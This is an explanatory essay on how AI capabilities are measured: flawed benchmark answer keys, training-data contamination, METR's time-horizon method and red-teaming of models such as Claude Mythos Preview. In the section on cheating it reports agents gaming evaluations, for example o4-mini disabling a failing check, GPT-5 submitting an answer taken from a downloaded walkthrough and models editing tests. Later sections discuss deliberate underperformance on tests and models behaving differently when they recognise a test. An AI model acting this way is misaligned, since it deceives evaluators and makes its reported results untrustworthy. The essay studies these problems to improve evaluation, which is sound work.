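A wrong answer key has the same effect as an overly strict test. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revised version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. backlist's *FrontierMath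 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well, but were a poor measure of how much mathematics they could do.

Tests can also accept code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines this for agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. The Decoder adds that many of the rejected changes had functional errors and did not fix the underlying problem, so the maintainers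 were not objecting only to style.

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them judge changes written by humans and adjusted the results accordingly, but the gap remained. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, reports that the share of changes maintainers would accept averages 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. It also mentions weaker evidence that this share has grown more slowly than the scores.

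The agents had only one chance, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the change, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The study also covers only three projects and older agents, so the figure of one half may not apply to current models. But it shows that code can pass the tests without being usable, so a score of 60% probably overstates the share of real problems an agent can resolve.

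SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct solutions and accepts some that do not work. These errors may partly cancel out in the total score, but not reliably, because the balance between them changes as models improve.

### Answers that models remember or look up

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, although the benchmark's 84% ceiling assumes that models can't pass the flawed tasks. One task required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

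To test whether other models had also been trained on the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and could vary its approach over 15 turns, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some human-written fixes or task descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

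OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data, and stopped reporting the score. The examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points each model gained from memorization, so contamination could explain most of the recent gains or only a small part.

A benchmark can lose its value even if none of its questions leak. When many developers try to raise the same score, they keep the techniques that happen to suit that test. As Bean and colleagues point out, this effectively contaminates the benchmark even when everyone acts in good faith.

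Agents can also find answers during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent obtains information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, a form of reward hacking in which it exploits a gap in the scoring.

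GPT-5, for example, had to break into a system to find a secret string. Instead, it downloaded an online walkthrough, searched it for text in the right format and submitted the result. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to repair code failing an internal check, but it disabled the check. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server unresponsive, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped answering.

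Successful cheating was usually rare. It made up at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and a similar share on SWE-bench Verified. The share was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which agents attack known software flaws, partly because several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. Averages can also hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five solutions that passed the tests without really fixing the problem came from o4-mini, and they added one point to its score.

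Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores them before grading.

The low rates come from models available in 2025 and may not hold for later ones. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on them in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

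Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the logs, closing loopholes and giving agents clear rules. They also want evaluators to agree on which tools agents may use for each benchmark. Choosing these tools involves a trade-off. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software they needed, but o3 used it to look up how the project's programmers had fixed the problem.

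### Tests that run out and scores that are too low

Even a sound benchmark may not be useful for long. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models gained almost as much in two months, even in the Standard harness. Once a test is saturated, the remaining gaps between models may reflect chance and a few bad questions. Saturation can also occur well below 100%, since a model that solves every sound task may still fail the broken ones, and an evaluator who doesn't know this could mistake those failures for a limit of the models.

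Limits on tokens and running time can also make a score understate a model's ability. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI requires a model to submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and ends the conversation after a million. Each piece of Python code that the model runs may take at most 30 seconds. These limits make sense for comparing models, since they are the same for every model and keep costs under control. But a model that could solve a problem with more tokens or running time gets no points for it.

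Models can also lose points because of the answer format. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required a specific format, which some models have trouble producing. Complicated instructions also lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, which exaggerates the gap between them and stronger models. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting and instruction-following separately and letting models try again after a formatting error. Scaffolds can also hide a model's ability, as ARC Prize's did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

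### Connecting scores to claims

Auditors can repair individual questions, but someone still has to decide what a score on the repaired test means. Salaudeen and colleagues propose starting from the claim that the score is meant to support. The evaluator asks whether the claim concerns something directly measurable and whether the test measured that thing or something else, then looks for the evidence needed to infer the claim from what was measured.

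Suppose a model does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claiming that the model can answer such questions requires showing that the set covers the relevant fields and that the result holds for new questions. Claiming that it would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam requires evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results. Claiming that it can reason in general requires much more, including evidence that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not merely reflect memory.

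METR's study shows why this approach is useful. SWE-bench scores are direct evidence about whether code passes tests, and METR had to measure separately whether maintainers would accept it. But the approach would not have uncovered the faulty tests, because engineers had to read the tasks to find them. Salaudeen and colleagues also describe their ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective, so two careful evaluators might disagree. They say that claims about reasoning and other constructs require an explicit account of how the abilities of AI systems relate to one another, which does not yet exist.

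*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should develop such an account before they build any benchmarks. It compares three theories of construct validity. According to Denny Borsboom's causal theory, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because research on their internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is.

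Freiesleben prefers the theory of Cronbach and Meehl, who define a construct by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. For reasoning, researchers would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a logical syllogism. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning, and test whether scores from many models show the expected pattern.

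If scores on different benchmarks do not relate to each other as a theory of abilities predicts, either the benchmarks or the theory must be wrong, and it is hard to know which. Freiesleben cites studies that suggest some models score extremely high on reasoning but very low on working memory. Perhaps one of the tests is bad, or perhaps language models can have one ability without the other. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is a sensible first step, but someone who always blamed the benchmark would never discover that a theory of human abilities does not fit language models.

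Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, rejects the human theory as a starting point. Language models differ from people in that their performance rises predictably with their size, so a method designed for people may mistake size for an ability. Kearns estimates abilities from the results themselves and includes size explicitly. In simplified form, the score b of one model on one test is

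b = l₁c₁ + l₂c₂ + … + l₅c₅ + e,

and each of the five abilities depends on size through

c = w log n + u.

Here c is the model's level of an ability, l is how heavily the test draws on that ability, and e is measurement error, for example from a wrong answer key. The model's size, n, is its number of parameters (the values it learns in training), w is how strongly the ability grows with size, and u is the part of the ability that size does not explain. Scores tend to rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow, so Kearns transforms them to allow for this before fitting the equations.

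Kearns applied the method to 4,395 publicly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles and questions about language. A conventional analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and was correlated with model size. In the new analysis, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general ability reported in earlier research is best understood as a proxy for size.

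The results give this conclusion only limited support. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out of the equations, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, almost the same as before. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The new method predicted performance on unseen tasks with a lower average error than its main alternative (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Applying the method to frontier models would also require knowing their sizes, which leading developers often keep secret.

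### What shared benchmarks do well

Even flawed benchmarks give developers a common target, as ImageNet did. Salaudeen and colleagues note that a new training method that improves results on several benchmarks also tends to help on new, real-world tasks. A test with many bad questions can still rank models fairly well, as FrontierMath did.

Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, even compared with models of similar size. In the data that Kearns analysed, the average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size.

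The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, takes advantage of this agreement. It combines results from many benchmarks and jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's overall capability. The index can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both, and its scale can continue after individual benchmarks are saturated. An error in one benchmark also affects the index less than it affects that benchmark's own score.

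This protection works best when the errors in different benchmarks are independent. Many benchmarks draw their questions from public material, and if developers train their models on that material, many scores can rise together and raise the index.

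## Measuring capability by the length of task a model can complete

Scores from an easy benchmark and a hard one can't go on the same chart, because a percentage point means something different on each. METR, the nonprofit behind the study of maintainers described above, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

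The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

### From human times to a curve

METR needs tasks easy enough for early models and hard enough for recent ones. Its current suite has 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down into 66 software actions that take less than a minute, 157 longer tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five research-engineering problems from another called RE-Bench. One of the longer tasks is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any twice. It has a 3,000-word specification and a recorded human time of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

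METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours count as two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or the time someone took while checking the task.

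METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check runs that look like reward hacking and correct their scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes it, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The constant e is about 2.718. METR picks the h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms of time, each doubling of task length changes the odds by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

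To find the task length for another success rate p, the formula can be rearranged:

log₂ t = log₂ h − ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

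With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. This decline is gradual, so a user who needs reliable work can rely on the model only for much shorter tasks. Halving a task of 4 hours 49 minutes raises the predicted success rate only from 50% to 60%. The rate reaches 80% only when tasks are less than a tenth as long, and 90% when they take about 7 minutes. For a 16-hour task, the predicted rate is still 33%, which may be enough where results are easy to check.

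Extrapolating the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate would halve with each fixed increase in task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but its 80% horizon is 27 minutes. One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on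 the rest.

### How the suite lost its upper limit

METR (2026) released the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 58 more tasks than the original, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the trend depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

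In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A penalty that is too strong flattens the curve, and when a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The first four rows below are from January, before the correction.

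| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The upper end of an interval depends on the tasks a model fails. GPT-4 failed so many of the longer tasks that METR could put its horizon below seven minutes with some confidence. Opus 4.6 failed few, so there is little evidence of where its success rate would drop to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the very long ones are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, had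 predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, but Cotra does not take the exact figure literally.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Mythos Preview is higher than for Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower, which shows that these upper ends are not very reliable.

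The suite once gave good evidence that a model could not do day-long software tasks, at least with the tools and budget METR gave it. It can still show that a new model does at least as well as an older one, but it no longer sets a useful upper limit on what the best models can do. Adding longer tasks would restore that limit for a while, but having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

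### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

With so few hard tasks left, decisions about how to score individual runs can greatly change the result. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR counted these runs as failures for the lowest estimate and as successes for the highest. It does not consider any of the three robust.

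A small difference in results on the longest tasks can produce such a range. If Sol's curve had the slope calculated above for Opus 4.5, a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean a 45% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours would mean 84%. On five tasks, that is a difference of about two successes. This is only an illustration, because METR fits the curve to the whole suite, but the longest tasks strongly influence where it crosses 50%.

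Counting cheating as failure is safer than counting it as success, which is hard to defend if the question is whether the model can do the work. But it may set the horizon too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The 11.3 hours are therefore best read as what Sol demonstrated, and its true horizon may be much higher. To estimate that horizon more precisely, METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or a way to get the model to attempt them honestly.

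### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care METR took with its tasks but rejects the premise that human time is a sensible measure of their difficulty for a model. Language models struggle with some things that people do in seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, and easily do some that take people very long. METR replies mostly with empirical evidence. Within its suite, success tends to fall as human time rises, and an exponential trend fits the growth in horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear one.

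However, difficulty for AI does not rise as steadily with human time as the formula assumes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. It finds that difficulty barely increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but outside that range rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate can greatly change the 80% horizon.

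The human times are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the horizons, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successful attempts leaves out people who found the task too hard. If the human times are all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3.

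The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

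A narrow choice of tasks can also affect the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite, as used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Most came from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it for such contests. Most of the suite's tasks are unpublished, which makes them hard to memorise, but developers can still train models on similar ones.

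### Clean tasks and real jobs

METR agrees with several of its critics about what the tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that one can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

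METR explains in its tracker that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can automate a job, and it compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In other fields it has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. METR therefore concedes most of the objection, but its finding that models have quickly improved at self-contained software tasks still holds.

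OpenAI's update *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks for the company's staff. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

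A rough fit of METR's formula to the two October figures, treating each group of tasks as if it were at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives a slope of 0.46 per doubling, close to the value for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes for Google.

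Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's results to newer models, so the error could come from the extension as well as from METR's tasks. Some of the gap may also arise because METR measures task length by how long newcomers to a project take, and a specialist who knows the project can be much faster. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold, which would leave a factor of at least three unexplained. The time horizon on clean tasks is therefore a poor guide to the length of job a company can hand over to a model, even in software.

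METR changed its approach in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models and the abilities they would need for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and more open-ended tasks. METR found continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that call for judgement.

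In one of the new tasks, models design an evaluation and METR's researchers grade it. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they lack the automatic scoring that let METR run each task six times and compare models over several years. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

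## Red-teaming and the search for a model's best performance

Benchmark developers and METR choose their tasks before they test a model. In red-teaming, experts search for the most harmful or most capable behaviour a system will produce, using each result to decide what to try next. Some red teams test safeguards, to find out whether a user can get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Others test whether the model is capable of doing it. These teams prefer a version that rarely refuses, because they cannot learn what a model could do from a refusal.

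### How a capability red team works

A red team begins with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want and what they already have. For example, the team might test whether a model given a program's source code can find an unknown flaw in it and build a working attack, because "Can the model hack?" is too vague to test. Experts in the field then make many attempts using the model and suitable tools. They put more time and money into promising leads, check whether the results are real, and write an assessment of what the model can do and how much it matters.

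Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked in roughly this way on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the team put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and either reported a flaw with a demonstration or reported that it had found none. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy filtered out trivial reports, and human experts checked the most serious ones before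 the team notified the program's maintainers.

The team made about a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, while all the runs together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues note that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

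*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". One verified flaw shows that the model can find such a flaw, but not how often it would succeed. A red team picks its targets, drops what isn't working and puts more effort into what is, so its attempts are not a representative sample of any wider set of tasks.

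When a red team finds nothing, the model may lack the capability or the team may have failed to elicit it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the model and separated exploitable flaws from noise. However, Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. These successes show that a novice can get such a result, but they don't show that most would. A report of finding nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies who searched, for how long, with which tools and on which version of the model.

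### Why attack success rates are rarely comparable

Many red teams that test safeguards now publish an attack success rate. This is usually the share of goals the team achieved, such as getting the model to answer a particular harmful request, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. Teams differ in how many attempts they make at each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and others that reports success rates of 89% for a new method of attack and 31% for an established one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response with the established method. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 will work 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show that the new method is better. In another study, a model complied with 31% of 160 requests when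 the researchers asked each one once, without any special method. Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same requests 50 times each and got 83%, although they also used a different judge and settings.

The choice of goals matters too. Those 160 requests were supposed to break the rules of major AI companies, but one asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues consider only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the others is not necessarily unsafe.

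Finally, someone or something has to judge whether each attack worked. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will then average

tα + f(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful responses 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful responses and 30% of its safe ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second model. Researchers in one study noticed this kind of difference in practice. Their judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

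Scores on capability tests also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and how each counts success. Some use the average result of a single attempt, but OpenAI counts its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would score 30% under the first rule and almost certainly pass under the second.

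### Budget, tools and further training

A red team's failure to get a model to do something is weak evidence that the model can't do it, unless the team has tried hard to make it succeed. The number of tokens a model may use can affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its self-contained hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. On the sixth, it did so only after AISI removed the limit.

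AISI keeps the token limit because it wants to compare models over time, and because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do. In larger simulations it allows 100 million tokens, and it expects recent models would do even better with more.

Whether a model appears to have an ability can depend on the scaffold. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into exploits, or working attacks. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running any code it chose, on 21 flaws, and no other model reached it on any. One other model reached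 it on two flaws when given a proprietary scaffold.

Scoring rules can hide successes too. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, models have two hours to exploit each one. Mythos Preview broke in 226 times but got credit for only 157, because in the other cases it used a different flaw from the one assigned. The lower figure is right for a claim about exploiting a given flaw, and the higher one for a claim about breaking in by any route. Epoch AI estimates that the required attack is possible for only about 65% of the flaws. If so, the model exploited about 27% of the feasible targets, compared with 17% of the full set.

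Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can bring out abilities that prompts do not. The fine-tuned version of Codex described earlier solved more problems on the first attempt than the original did. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already, and anyone able to train it could bring that ability out. Extensive training may instead teach the model something new, and there is no sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching one. Outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune a company's model without the company's help, so an ability they fail to find might still appear after fine-tuning.

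A developer should read the logs before concluding that a weak result shows a real limit, because a model that stopped at a refusal or a broken tool never reached the hard part of the task. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, for example, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the sections on ordinary computer systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

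The developer should increase the budget until the results stop improving, try the best available scaffolds, fine-tune the model on similar tasks, and make enough attempts to detect a low but useful success rate. Users will probably find better ways to use the model after its release, so the developer should also leave a margin between the measured performance and any level that would be dangerous.

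### When a model recognises the test

A larger budget and more attempts help only if the model uses the capabilities it has. A model might detect that it is being tested from clues such as a network without real users, and then behave differently. Because of this evaluation awareness, a failure may not show that the model lacks a capability, though a success still shows that it has one.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In the experiments mentioned earlier, van der Weij and others trained a model to imitate a weaker one. This shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that models do it without such training. If a model did fail on purpose whenever it recognised a test, evaluators would learn no more about its ability from 3,000 failures than from thirty.

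Evaluators can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model solving hard tasks but failing easy ones, or scoring far below its predecessor. They can make the test look more like ordinary use and see whether the score rises. They can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may not write down everything that influences it.

Fine-tuning is probably a stronger check, because training on correct solutions pushes the model to perform well even if it had been holding back. It is not conclusive, since a model might learn to solve the training tasks and still underperform on others.

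### Thousands of reported vulnerabilities

The main evidence on Mythos Preview is its successes, which evaluation awareness does not undermine. Carlini and colleagues searched for unknown flaws partly because a model cannot have memorised one that nobody had discovered. They focused on errors in how programs use memory, which an automatic tool can confirm reliably. They report that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

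An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, each model had one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Mythos Preview achieved complete control on ten targets, and Opus 4.6 on none. At a rate of ten in 7,000, a test with a hundred runs would probably have recorded no successes.

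Outsiders could not check most of the larger claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Over 99% of the findings were still unpatched, so the team withheld the details to keep attackers from using them. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. Once the team releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the text has not changed, but a matching hash does not show that the vulnerability is real.

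Carlini and colleagues judged the quality of the model's findings from 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and the team extrapolated this result to the remaining findings. However, the team sends the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 reports are probably not typical of the rest.

Later figures support much of the claim. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates from Mythos Preview and confirmed 1,726. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates from all its Claude models by 2 November. The firms it engaged had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that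 the maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers had released 629 patches, a count Anthropic considers more reliable, although patches take time. These figures are ample evidence that Claude models find real flaws, but 83% of the candidates still had no outside review.

### One simulated network, ten attempts

AISI tested a different ability and counted every attempt. Its simulation The Last Ones is a company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

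With so few attempts, the simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. For an observed share p of n attempts, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

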